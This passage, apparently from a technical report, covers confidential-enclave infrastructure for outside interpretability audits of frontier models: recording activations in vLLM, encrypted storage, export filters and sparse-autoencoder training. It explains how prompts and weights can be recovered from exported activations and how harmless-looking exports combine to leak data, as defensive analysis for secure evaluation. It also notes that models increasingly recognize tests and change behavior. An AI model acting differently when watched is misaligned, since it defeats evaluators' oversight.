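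Two engine settings, prefix caching and chunked prefill, can spoil a prefill recording. Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values when prompts begin with the same text, so the model doesn't recompute those tokens and the recorder gets nothing for them. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which describes a system that checks activations inside vLLM, handles this by reading only the last token of each prompt, which vLLM always computes. A study that needs every token should turn prefix caching off. The same paper notes that splitting prompts into chunks slightly changes the computed values, much as switching GPU kernels would. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can occasionally send a token to a different expert. The second pass is therefore a very close but inexact copy of the original generation. It also can't be used for experiments that change activations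 while the model is generating text.

If recording has to happen during generation, the simplest change is to break the graph only at the hooked layers and leave the rest of the model on CUDA graphs. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that vLLM can do this, but they leave it as future work for vLLM-Lens. Each break would add at least two commands, one to copy the activation and one to start the next piece of the graph. At 31 microseconds per command, four hooked layers would add about 0.25 milliseconds to a step and 61 layers about 3.8 milliseconds, so this design suits a study of a few layers. The delay would be longer if the whole hooked layer had to run in eager mode.

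The more thorough solution is to **write the copy into the graph**. A copy from one fixed GPU address to another is an ordinary GPU operation, so CUDA can record it with the rest of the model and repeat it on every replay, without running Python or launching the copy separately. *Language Model Security Modules* does this with a fixed buffer for each batch's activations. It also writes the current step number to a second buffer, so the software can check whether the activations are new or left from an earlier step. Finally, it makes vLLM distinguish graphs that record activations from those that don't, because vLLM could otherwise load an old graph that records nothing.

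In version 1 of vLLM Hook, released in November 2026, Ko and colleagues made in-graph recording the default and kept PyTorch hooks as an eager-mode option. They describe the overhead during generation as small. Yu and colleagues report that their own tool, DMI-Lib, adds 0.4 to 6.8% overhead in offline batches and about 6% on average in moderate online serving. In their tests on a small Qwen3 model, most recording points left the output identical bit for bit, but recording queries and keys in bf16 changed it slightly because the extra step stopped the compiler from merging nearby operations.

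DMI-Lib copies activations into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that it reuses in rotation, and a CPU process empties the buffer in the background. If activations arrive faster than the link to the CPU can carry them, the tool either pauses the model or skips some requests, depending on the user's settings. An enclave study should use the pause setting, because skipping requests could bias the sample.

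DMI-Lib would probably need to store its list of recorded tensors differently in an enclave. It keeps the list in managed memory, CUDA's name for unified memory, which the CPU can read with little overhead. But Yang and colleagues found that unified memory became extremely slow in confidential mode. An enclave version could keep the list in ordinary GPU memory and copy it to the CPU together with a large block of activations.

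The buffers for in-graph recording must also fit in the memory budget. Recording all 61 layers for 32 requests takes 28 MB per decoding step, so a 1 GB buffer could hold about 36 steps before the CPU has to collect them. However, one 8,192-token prefill pass needs 7.2 GB. Dividing the layers among the GPUs would spread out both this memory and the encrypted traffic.

Most mistakes in the recorder produce plausible numbers instead of an error. It might save activations from an earlier step, attach them to the wrong request or include the padding rows that engines add to reach a standard batch size. Before a long run, the team should record a few dozen prompts with plain hooks in eager mode, one request at a time, and compare them with the fast recorder's output. The values should agree to within rounding for nearly every token, and the few mismatches should be scattered. A block of mismatches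 at the start of a document or at the boundary between two requests points to a bookkeeping error.

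## Storing activations under encryption and deciding what may leave

A study that needs its activations later usually has to store them on a disk that the machine's operator controls. Linux can encrypt data as it is written and decrypt it as it is read at about 4 GB/s per drive, which is fast enough to record one layer of the running example but slows down anyone who rereads the data many times. Raw activations normally stay inside the enclave until someone destroys the key, because they can expose both the reviewer's prompts and parts of the owner's weights.

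### From confidential VM memory to disk

The 16.8 MB block of layer-20 activations now sits decrypted in the confidential VM's private memory. Disk and network traffic has its own bounce buffer, a kernel staging area called SWIOTLB. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB on their B200 server and found that it carried traffic only for virtual disks and network cards, not for the GPU.

The two bounce buffers differ in one important way. The GPU's driver encrypts everything it puts in its buffer, while the kernel copies data into SWIOTLB exactly as it finds it. If the recorder writes raw activations to an ordinary disk, the operator can read them. Encryption therefore has to happen earlier, in private memory. Linux does this with dm-crypt, a kernel layer between the file system and the disk driver:

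1. The file system divides the block into about 4,100 sectors of 4 KB.
2. dm-crypt encrypts each sector, using a key held in private memory.
3. The kernel copies the encrypted sectors into SWIOTLB.
4. The drive, or the hypervisor acting for it, collects them from there.

Reading reverses these steps but keeps a CPU core busy for longer, as Afranji (2026) describes in *Deferring SWIOTLB Bounce to Reduce Heavy CPU Utilization*. When a drive finishes a read, a core runs a short routine called an interrupt handler, which normally only does cleanup. In a confidential VM, the handler also copies all of the data out of SWIOTLB, and the core's other work has to wait until it finishes. A team should therefore keep disk interrupts away from the cores that decrypt GPU traffic or run the model's scheduler.

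GPUDirect Storage, an NVIDIA feature that lets a drive write directly into GPU memory, would avoid this detour, but it almost certainly doesn't work in confidential mode. The GPU blocks outside devices from its protected memory, which is probably also why NVIDIA's 2025 release notes rule out GPUDirect RDMA, the equivalent feature for network cards. NVIDIA's storage library can fall back to copying through CPU memory, so code written for GPUDirect Storage may run without an error and still take the slow route. A team should assume that every cached activation will pass through the CPU in both directions.

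### Tampering and old copies

dm-crypt normally uses a cipher mode called AES-XTS, which mixes each sector's number into the encryption so that identical sectors look different on disk. AES-XTS adds no extra data, so it can't reveal whether anyone has changed a sector. If the operator alters one byte of an encrypted sector, 16 bytes decrypt to random values. In a bf16 cache, those bytes are eight numbers, some of which may be enormous, and SAE training would carry on without an error.

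Integrity protection detects modified ciphertext. A second kernel layer, dm-integrity, stores a tag with each sector. dm-crypt computes the tag with a secret key, either by using a cipher that produces tags itself, such as AES-GCM, or by adding a keyed hash to AES-XTS. On each read, the kernel checks the tag and returns an error if it doesn't match.

A valid tag doesn't prove that the data is current. Suppose the enclave writes a sector on Monday and overwrites it on Tuesday. The operator keeps a copy of Monday's encrypted sector and tag and restores both on Wednesday. The key and sector number haven't changed, so the check succeeds and the enclave reads Monday's data. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) call this a rollback attack in *CVM-Store* and point out that confidential VMs have no built-in hardware counter that could expose it. Intel's older SGX enclaves did have counters, but each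 update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters could wear out within days. Their research storage system, also called CVM-Store, relies on a trusted counter service outside the machine instead.

A cache of activations is mostly protected against an operator who restores old disk contents, because the recorder writes each sector once. If every run uses a fresh key, the only older version the operator can return is the blank sector from when the disk was formatted, and the loading code can reject vectors that are all zeros. Records that change are more exposed. For example, if the enclave keeps a running total of how much data a researcher has exported, restoring last week's disk would return the total to last week's value. A party who doesn't control the machine should keep that total.

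Once the cache is complete, the team can make it read-only and protect it with dm-verity. This kernel layer hashes every 4 KB block, then repeatedly hashes the hashes until one 32-byte root hash remains. Tinfoil (2026) uses it for model weights, because attestation covers only what was loaded at launch and the weights are read from disk later. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel's startup settings, which the attestation report covers. Any block that doesn't match the hash then causes a read error.

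dm-verity would also let a reviewer prove which activations a result came from. Its hashes add about 0.8% to the size, or 115 GB for a 14.3 TB cache. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package 554 GB of Kimi K2 weights, and at that rate packaging the cache would take nearly six hours. dm-verity doesn't encrypt the data, so the team would still need dm-crypt underneath.

### How long 14.3 TB takes

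Sommer and colleagues measured reads from a fast NVMe drive in an ordinary VM and in an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM. The last column applies the confidential VM's speeds to the running example's cache for one layer and a billion tokens.

| Protection | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM | Reading 14.3 TB in the confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s | 36 minutes |
| AES-XTS | 10.3 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s | 58 minutes |
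| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.9 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s | 58 minutes |
| AEGIS-128, a newer cipher with tags | 8.1 GB/s | 5.1 GB/s | 47 minutes |
| dm-verity, without encryption | 3.4 GB/s | 2.5 GB/s | 94 minutes |

The confidential VM loses half its speed even without disk encryption, mainly because of the extra copying through SWIOTLB. Adding tags to AES-XTS doesn't reduce speed further, but it raises CPU use from 46% to 68%. There is therefore little reason to leave tags out, provided that the server has enough spare cores for the GPU copies too.

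*SGX-LKL* (2019) found a similar pattern on SGX enclaves with a much slower drive. AES-XTS reduced read speed from 510 to 320 MB/s. That is 63% of the unencrypted speed, the same share as in the newer test. Integrity protection reduced it further, to 230 MB/s.

If encrypted writes also run at about 4 GB/s, writing the cache takes an hour and reading it back takes another. Writing may take longer with dm-integrity in its default mode, which writes each sector to a journal first. On a recent server, the GPU's encrypted link can carry the same data in 24 minutes each way, so **the disk limits how fast a cache can be reread**. On a server whose GPU link runs at only 4 GB/s, the disk and the GPU link take about the same time.

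A single drive can easily keep up with recording one layer, which produces only 0.7 GB/s even at 50,000 tokens per second. Recording all 61 layers at that speed would take about eleven such drives.

Using several drives may also speed up rereading. Sommer and colleagues used a 3.8 TB drive, and this cache would need four of that size just to fit. If all four kept up 4.1 GB/s at once, the GPU link would become the limit, but every drive also needs CPU time for copying and decryption. CVM-Store speeds up a single drive by encrypting data while other transfers are in progress. It reached 14.3 GB/s for reads and 7.1 GB/s for writes on a single core, fast enough to read the cache in 17 minutes. Adopting it would give the model's owner more storage software to review.

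A TDX server needs its own test because these figures come from SEV-SNP, and the two technologies handle calls to the hypervisor differently. The test should use the study's own loading code, since software can load data much more slowly than the hardware allows. Phala reports that the default loader on a confidential B300 took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model, though the hardware could have moved the same data in under a minute.

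Network storage is probably slower than a local drive. Sending 14.3 TB over a 10 Gb/s connection takes at least 3.2 hours. Encryption used to slow transfers much further. *SGX-LKL* reached 8.4 Gb/s over a plain connection but only 2 Gb/s through an encrypted tunnel, because decryption was the bottleneck. On the newer CPU that Sommer and colleagues used, a confidential VM encrypted more than 4 GB/s (32 Gb/s) with AES-GCM, so the connection and the bounce buffer are now more likely to limit the speed.

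### Choosing a place for the cache

| Place | Speed | After the VM restarts | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM memory | No disk or network path | Lost | Buffers and small caches |
| Local NVMe drive | About 4 GB/s per drive, encrypted | Readable if the key survives | Data for repeated training passes |
| Network volume | At most 1.25 GB/s on a 10 Gb/s link | Readable if the key survives, from another machine too | Caches that several runs share |
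| Object storage | The same, plus a delay for each request | The same | Archives |

Confidential VM memory is the simplest place to store activations when they fit. The CPU already encrypts this memory, so an in-memory file system needs no disk encryption or SWIOTLB copies. A VM with 2 TB free could hold one layer's activations for 140 million tokens.

Local drives suit SAE training, which reads the cache repeatedly. Cloud providers often wipe these drives when a customer releases the machine, so a cache that must last longer belongs on a network volume or in object storage. The enclave should encrypt each file before uploading it to object storage, because the provider handles the key if its own service encrypts the files.

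Owners already store their weights this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept ordinary cloud storage for encrypted weights because nobody can decrypt them without the key, and NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists a registry, an object store or an encrypted volume as places to keep them. The same reasoning applies to activations. Making every file the same size reveals less to the provider, as it does with GPU transfers.

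### Keys, restarts and deletion

The safest place for the cache's key is the enclave's memory. In the design Trask and colleagues describe, disk keys exist only there, and the processor destroys the key to that memory when the enclave stops. The cache then becomes unreadable. This is fine after a one-day study but a risk during a longer one, because confidential GPUs sometimes need a reboot and the host can switch off the enclave at any time.

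A longer study therefore needs a key service, which can return the key after a restart. The usual arrangement is envelope encryption:

1. The enclave encrypts the cache with a data key.
2. The key service encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service. The enclave stores the encrypted data key next to the cache.
3. After a restart, the enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public half in its attestation report.
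4. The key service checks the report, decrypts the data key and sends it back in a form that only the temporary private key can open.

Whoever runs the key service can change its rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the access policy and decrypts the weights. In a joint study, the owner could make the same edit to read the reviewer's data. One remedy is to split the data key into two shares, $K = K_{\text{owner}} \oplus K_{\text{reviewer}}$, and have each side's key service hold one. Neither share alone reveals anything about $K$, so the enclave can open the cache only if both services approve its report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service and, for the riskiest models, keeping it offline until someone needs it.

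Software updates can lock the team out of its own data, because even a one-line fix to the recorder changes the hash that the key service checks. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes a stricter version in which a security chip in the server releases the disk key only if the VM's launch measurement is correct, so there is no remote policy to update. Before recording, the team should agree on how both sides will approve a new hash, and should test the procedure on a small cache.

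Keeping the analysis code out of the launch image reduces the problem, because the launch hash stays the same when the analysis changes and the cache stays readable. Trask and colleagues do this by having each side upload its code after launch. But the hash then no longer shows which analysis ran, so the enclave has to keep a reliable record of approvals.

Keys also make deletion practical, because destroying every copy of the key makes the files unreadable, including any copies the operator may have made. Overwriting the files would leave those copies intact. If the key existed only in the enclave's memory, shutting the enclave down destroys it. With a key service, both sides have to delete their keys and any backups, and cloud key services often impose a waiting period first. Deleting keys has no effect on data that has already left the enclave unencrypted.

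### What raw activations give away

Activations can reveal the prompts that produced them, especially to the model's owner. At the start of the network, each residual vector is a row copied from the token table, so anyone with the table can look up the token. Later layers mix in information from earlier tokens, but someone who has the weights can still recover the prompt one token at a time. For the first token, they run all 163,840 entries in Kimi K2's vocabulary up to the recorded layer and keep the one whose activation matches best. They then repeat this for each later token, using the tokens already recovered as context.

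For a 1,000-token prompt, this takes at most 164 million token computations, or about 55 minutes at 50,000 tokens per second. Trying the most likely tokens first would be much faster. The method needs activations for consecutive tokens, so shuffling the cache makes it harder to decode, but a single vector may still be enough to identify its token. A reviewer with secret test questions therefore has good reason to keep raw activations from the owner.

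The owner's worry is the weights, and parts of them follow from simple algebra. The final matrix $W$ turns a vector $h$ of 7,168 numbers into 163,840 logits, $z = Wh$. However many logit vectors someone collects, they span at most 7,168 dimensions, so counting the dimensions reveals the model's hidden width. If the researcher also has the vectors $h$ that went into $W$, then 7,168 independent pairs are enough to solve for the whole matrix:

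$$W = ZH^{-1}$$

Here the columns of $H$ are the activations and the columns of $Z$ are the matching logits. At 16 bits, the activations take 103 MB and the logits take 2.3 GB. Together they are enough to recover about 1.2 billion of the model's trillion parameters, apart from rounding errors. MLP layers are nonlinear, so their weights can't be recovered by solving one equation, but pairs of their inputs and outputs are the data someone would need to train an imitation, such as a transcoder.

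Even the shape of the exported data reveals details of the model. One vector shows the hidden width, and a set with one vector per layer shows the number of layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can consider even the size of the weights or serving code highly sensitive. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model such as Kimi K2, but it may determine whether the owner of a closed model permits the study.

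### Controls on what leaves

Pour Demain's proposed harness, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, lets the researcher record activations, steer the model by changing them, study which experts it uses and compute gradients with respect to the input. This all happens inside the enclave, and a separate layer restricts and monitors what the researcher exports. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design, with a standard interface for these measurements and an export pipeline that limits how much anyone could extract. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

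Google's Encrypted Zone software has a working filter for a simpler case. Google says it strips out any metric a program tries to export unless someone declared the metric's name and range of labels in advance. In interpretability, a similar filter could pass "average probe score for deceptive answers" and block any statistic the researcher thought of halfway through the run.

The results that researchers most often want to take out vary enormously in size:

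| Export, for the running example | Size | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score per answer, 10,000 answers | 40 KB | Low |
| A linear probe | 29 KB | Shows the hidden width |
| Mean activation for one class of prompts, 61 layers | 1.7 MB | Small classes expose single prompts |
| Probe scores for a billion tokens | 4 GB | Many probes together rebuild the activations |
| Covariance matrices, 61 layers | 12.5 GB | Show the main directions the model uses |
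| An SAE with a million latents | 29 GB | Large enough to hide stolen weights |
| Raw activations, one layer, a billion tokens | 14.3 TB | Prompts and parts of the weights |

A daily limit on how much data may leave the enclave is a useful first barrier. At 100 MB a day, copying the trillion-parameter model's weights at 8 bits would take 27 years. Exporting a trained SAE would take 290 days under the same limit, so it needs separate approval, and somebody has to check that the file contains an SAE. An evaluator whom the owner already trusts might get looser limits for a short period. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting access in time and rate, and cites Apollo Research's rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as a precedent.

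Even with size limits, someone can recover an activation by combining several results that look harmless individually. Suppose the filter releases the mean $m_n$ of $n$ activations, and later the mean $m_{n+1}$ after one more prompt joins the class. Anyone with both means can recover the new prompt's activation almost exactly by computing $(n+1)\,m_{n+1} - n\,m_n$. Probe scores can also be combined. Each score is one linear equation in the activation, so scores from 7,168 independent probes on the same token are enough to solve for the whole vector. The filter should therefore require large groups, count how many probes have scored each token and keep this history across sessions.

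Adding random noise to the averages makes subtraction less useful. Google's *Future directions* lists this as planned for Encrypted Zone, with enough noise to hide whether any one person's data was included. The noise barely changes the average for a class with thousands of prompts but can obscure a real effect in a class of 20. Tlaie and Farrell also include noise among their controls for outside evaluations, along with role-based releases, bandwidth limits and tamper-proof logs.

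Error messages and crash reports need the same care, because a failed program may print the tensor it was working on. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends letting operators see the machine's health, capacity and failures, but not decrypted intermediate data. It also advises turning off the logging of prompts and responses by default.

### When the analysis isn't planned in advance

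Researchers can reasonably object that interpretability is exploratory. They notice an odd cluster of activations, look at the examples behind it and think of a test they hadn't planned. A filter that passes only pre-declared statistics blocks this, and waiting for approval at each step could make a week's work take months. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck in their trials, which only ran prompts.

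Evaluators also argue that the need for such work is growing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that models increasingly recognize tests and may change their behavior, which weakens evaluations based only on what a model writes. The British defense institute RUSI recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations, but also that evaluators get no more access or data than they need.

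Exploration requires less raw data than it seems to. If the researcher supplied the prompts, the enclave can return the positions of interesting tokens instead of their activations, and the researcher can look up the text in their own copy. A prompt number and a token position take 8 bytes, so the 100 strongest examples for each of 10,000 latents come to 8 MB. Keeping the encrypted cache also lets the researcher run new analyses without rerunning the model.

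Researchers can also do much of their exploring outside the enclave. They can develop code on an open model of similar design, as Trask and colleagues do with mock versions of the real model, and bring it in once it works. This helps less with behavior that appears only in the closed model, and that behavior may be the reason for the study. The researcher could then work in a supervised clean room, viewing plots of raw activations without being able to take files out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends clean rooms and session monitoring for the most sensitive technical information. The owner still has to trust the researcher with what they remember or write down, but this is far less than a disk could hold.

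The most workable compromise is probably to restrict the form of exports tightly while allowing most computation inside the enclave. Both sides could approve a few export formats in advance, such as scores, averages over at least 100 prompts and lists of token positions, with a daily limit for each. The researcher could then run new analyses without asking, as long as the code runs in a sandbox that has no access to the weights and can send data out only through these approved exports. Sandboxing the recording code is hard because it runs in the same process as the model. Analysis of a finished cache is easier to isolate because it can run in a second enclave that holds the activations and never receives the weights.

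## Training sparse autoencoders inside the enclave

The earlier estimates for training an SAE on one layer assumed a billion different activations, which take 14.3 TB in the running example. Recent tests on smaller models suggest that far fewer are enough. An SAE with 65,536 latents learned almost as much when trained repeatedly on 80 million activations. That many would take 1.15 TB in the running example, which fits in the memory of a large confidential VM.

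### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into latent strengths, and a decoder, which turns those strengths back into an approximate activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used this version on OpenAI's GPT-4:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + W_{\text{dec}}\, f$$

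Here $h$ is the activation and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every latent a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used an older design with no fixed $k$. It sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, that grows with the total strength of the active latents. The penalty makes most strengths zero but also shrinks the rest, and someone has to tune $\lambda$ to get the desired sparsity. Of two newer variants, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, so a complicated token can use more of them, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

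Training repeats the same few steps:

1. Take a batch of several thousand activations and scale them to a standard length.
2. Compute $f$ and $\hat{h}$ for each one, and the average squared error.
3. Compute the gradient of the error and adjust both matrices, usually with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter.
4. Rescale each dictionary entry to length 1.

A latent that stops firing gets no gradient, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They fixed most of this by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains a few hundred dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. The extra loss adds about 10% to the computation.

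### Parameters and optimizer memory

The two matrices hold $2 \times 7{,}168 \times D$ parameters for a dictionary of $D$ latents. In ordinary 32-bit training, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 4 for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages.

| Latents | Parameters | Training state | Finished SAE at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.94 billion | 15 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 15 billion | 240 GB | 30 GB |

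The larger SAE doesn't fit in the 183 GB of memory on a single B200, so it has to be split across several GPUs. Its scores also take up memory before TopK discards most of them. For a batch of 4,096 activations and a million latents, they take 17 GB at 32 bits.

Lower precision saves memory, but it works well only for some parts of training. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) compared eleven mixes of precision on two models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Storing the weights in bf16 made almost no difference to the results. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits appeared harmless on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but the error was 23 times the full-precision figure on the very large activations at the start of a sequence, which that training had excluded. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities set by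 the remainder, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision figure and added 1.6% to the time per step.

With those settings, a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream is 2,304 wide, peaked at 45.5 GiB on one H100. If memory grows in proportion to width, the running example would need about 152 GB, which fits on one B200. The memory saving matters most when the SAE shares GPUs with the model. The trillion-parameter model leaves about 261 GB free on eight B200s, so with 240 GB of training state, only about 21 GB would remain for activations.

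### Storing, streaming or reusing activations

A team can supply the activations in three ways. The figures below are for one layer, 65,536 latents and a billion training examples, counting repeats. They assume the model processes 14,000 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire reported for its Kimi K2 harvest.

| Method | Storage | Model running time | GPU to CPU | CPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
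| Store everything, train later | 14.3 TB on disk | 20 hours | 14.3 TB | 14.3 TB per SAE |
| Train as activations appear | 14 GB in GPU memory | 20 hours per run | None | None |
| Reuse 80 million activations | 1.15 TB in VM memory | 1.6 hours | 1.15 TB | 14.3 TB, or 1.15 TB if they then fit in GPU memory |

**Storing all activations** lets a team train many SAEs from one run of the model, which is why Gemma Scope kept its 20 PiB. Draye and colleagues found that reading cached activations was faster than recomputing them, and that this saved more time than filling the cache took once training had reused each activation enough times. In an enclave, the disadvantages are that the disk must be encrypted and that the team has much more sensitive data to account for and delete.

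Streaming leaves nothing on disk, and no activations cross the encrypted link if the SAE trains on the GPUs that run the model. However, the SAE uses memory that the model also needs, and any SAE added later takes another 20 hours. Training all the SAEs at once helps, because they can share forward passes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes doing this for all the layers studied in a model.

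Reusing activations shortens the time spent running the model, which processes only 80 million tokens, but the SAE still trains on the same number of examples. Unless the buffer fits in GPU memory, the activations cross the encrypted link again each time they are reused.

That crossing is less of a problem than the earlier transfer times suggest, because training a large SAE uses data slowly. In the Goodfire tests, an SAE with 1.2 billion parameters took 0.18 seconds per batch of 4,096 on an H100 at full precision. Scaled to 0.94 billion parameters, that is about 30,000 activations per second, or 0.42 GB/s. Eight GPUs would read 3.4 GB/s, just within the speed of one encrypted drive. The enclave's slow links matter less for wider SAEs, which do more arithmetic per activation. An SAE with a million latents does 16 times as much, so eight H100s would read only about 0.2 GB/s and take roughly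 19 hours to process a billion examples.

### Why training needs shuffled activations

Activations from neighboring tokens resemble each other. If a batch came from one long document about tax law, the gradient would push the SAE towards tax law, and the next document would push it somewhere else. Training is steadier when each batch mixes tokens from many documents.

A partial shuffle is often good enough and avoids holding the whole dataset in memory, which a full shuffle seems to require. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* found that a buffer of a million tokens, drawn from many documents and shuffled before each batch, gave a reasonably uniform mix. In the running example, that buffer takes 14.3 GB.

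A dataset too large for memory can still be fully shuffled in two stages. A program first sends each activation to one of, say, 100 files at random, then loads the files one at a time and shuffles each in memory. For 14.3 TB, each file would hold about 143 GB, which fits easily in VM memory. The recorder can do the random assignment when it first writes the data, which avoids reading and rewriting the whole cache. It should store the document number and token position with each vector, because researchers will need them to look up the text that activated a latent.

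### How many different activations are enough

The figure of 80 million comes from a paper that Koriagin and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026. They separated the number of examples the SAE trains on from the number of different activations among those examples. Most SAE training treats the two as one quantity.

Their main experiment used layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, web text, and BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. They trained four dictionary sizes on budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples. For each combination they tried eight buffer sizes, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it, for a total of 96 runs. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE reproduces, and looked for the smallest buffer that came within half a percentage point of the best result.

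The table gives their results for the largest budget and the space each buffer would take in the running example. The last column assumes that the team uses eight B200s and removes the model from GPU memory before training.

| Latents | Different activations needed | Best explained variance | Size in the running example | Fastest place that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 20 million | 65.3% | 0.29 TB | GPU memory |
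| 32k | 40 million | 68.1% | 0.57 TB | GPU memory |
| 64k | 80 million | 70.3% | 1.15 TB | GPU memory |
| 128k | 160 million | 72.0% | 2.29 TB | A very large VM, or one encrypted drive |

The buffer doubles in size whenever the dictionary does. For the three smaller dictionaries, the buffer was the same size at 640 million examples as at 1.28 billion, so training for longer did not require more stored data.

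Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to the 96 runs. It converts $U$ different activations, seen over $N$ training examples, into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

$R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Explained variance then follows from the dictionary size and the equivalent count:

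$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$$

These constants reproduce the measured values when $D$ is in thousands and activation counts are in millions. With 64k latents, $R^*$ is about 11.6. Eighty million activations, repeated to make a billion training examples, are equivalent to about 660 million fresh ones, and the SAE's explained variance falls by 0.35 percentage points. Ten million activations repeated 100 times are equivalent to 126 million fresh ones, and explained variance falls by about 2.7 points.

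The same pattern appeared at layers 5 and 25, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Yeung's compression experiments offer some independent support. When Yeung tripled the training of a GPT-2 SAE, agreement between random seeds was almost the same with fresh text (33.4%) as with a reread cache (33.3%).

The paper's claim that quality depends mainly on the number of different activations is slightly too strong for wide dictionaries. The 128k SAE rose from 71.1% to 72.0% when the budget doubled from 640 million to 1.28 billion, so it was still improving at the smaller budget. The type of text also matters. With 32k latents, mathematical text required 80 million activations, compared with 40 million for web text and Python code. Each result comes from a single training run and has no error bars.

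Other measures of quality mostly held up at the recommended buffer sizes. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents stayed high, and probing accuracy barely changed. But feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should catch, got somewhat worse for two of the three dictionary sizes tested when a bigger buffer made the data more varied.

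Rare features are the bigger concern for a safety review. Explained variance hardly changes if the SAE misses a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens. A random buffer of 80 million tokens has about a 45% chance of containing no example of it, and repeating the buffer can't add one. A billion different tokens would contain about ten examples but take 14.3 TB to store. A reviewer who cares about deception, for example, should instead add text to the buffer that is likely to trigger it.

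### Wider dictionaries

Koriagin and colleagues tested no autoencoder wider than 128k latents, so the figures for a million latents are guesses. Continuing the doubling pattern gives 1.28 billion different activations, or 18 TB in the running example. The fitted formula gives about 700 million, or 10 TB, for a run of 10 billion examples. It also puts $R^*$ below 3, so repeating activations soon stops helping. With either estimate, the team should store the data on several encrypted drives or stream it.

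Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE was at the upper end for that period, with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. They split it 512 ways and still ran out of compute before it converged. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with about 65% in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, so this estimate uses the running example's. At that width, an SAE as large as the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4 would have 240 billion parameters and need 3.8 TB of training state, which is more than eight B300s can hold. Storing its 40 billion training activations would take 573 TB. A confidential rack of 72 GPUs could hold the training state, but anyone training the SAE there would have to stream the activations or reuse a small part of them.

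### How much confidential mode slows training

Two 2026 studies measured language-model training in confidential mode. The headline slowdown was 10 to 13% in one and 18 to 32% in the other. Asad and Grunseid report the increase in step time, while Verma and Drean report the drop in throughput, so the table converts everything to step time. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

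| Study | Model and method | GPUs | Longer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200 | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, bf16 | 8 B200 | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 8-bit | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% |
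| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 48% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That can't explain Verma and Drean's results on H200s, which don't encrypt those links. Verma and Drean point to overhead in each step, such as launching GPU work and moving data between CPU and GPU. LoRA loses the most because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much the same coordination. The software probably matters too. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, which is built for large-scale training, and their steps lasted 2 to 18 seconds. Verma and Drean used ready-made fine-tuning recipes, whose steps may be shorter.

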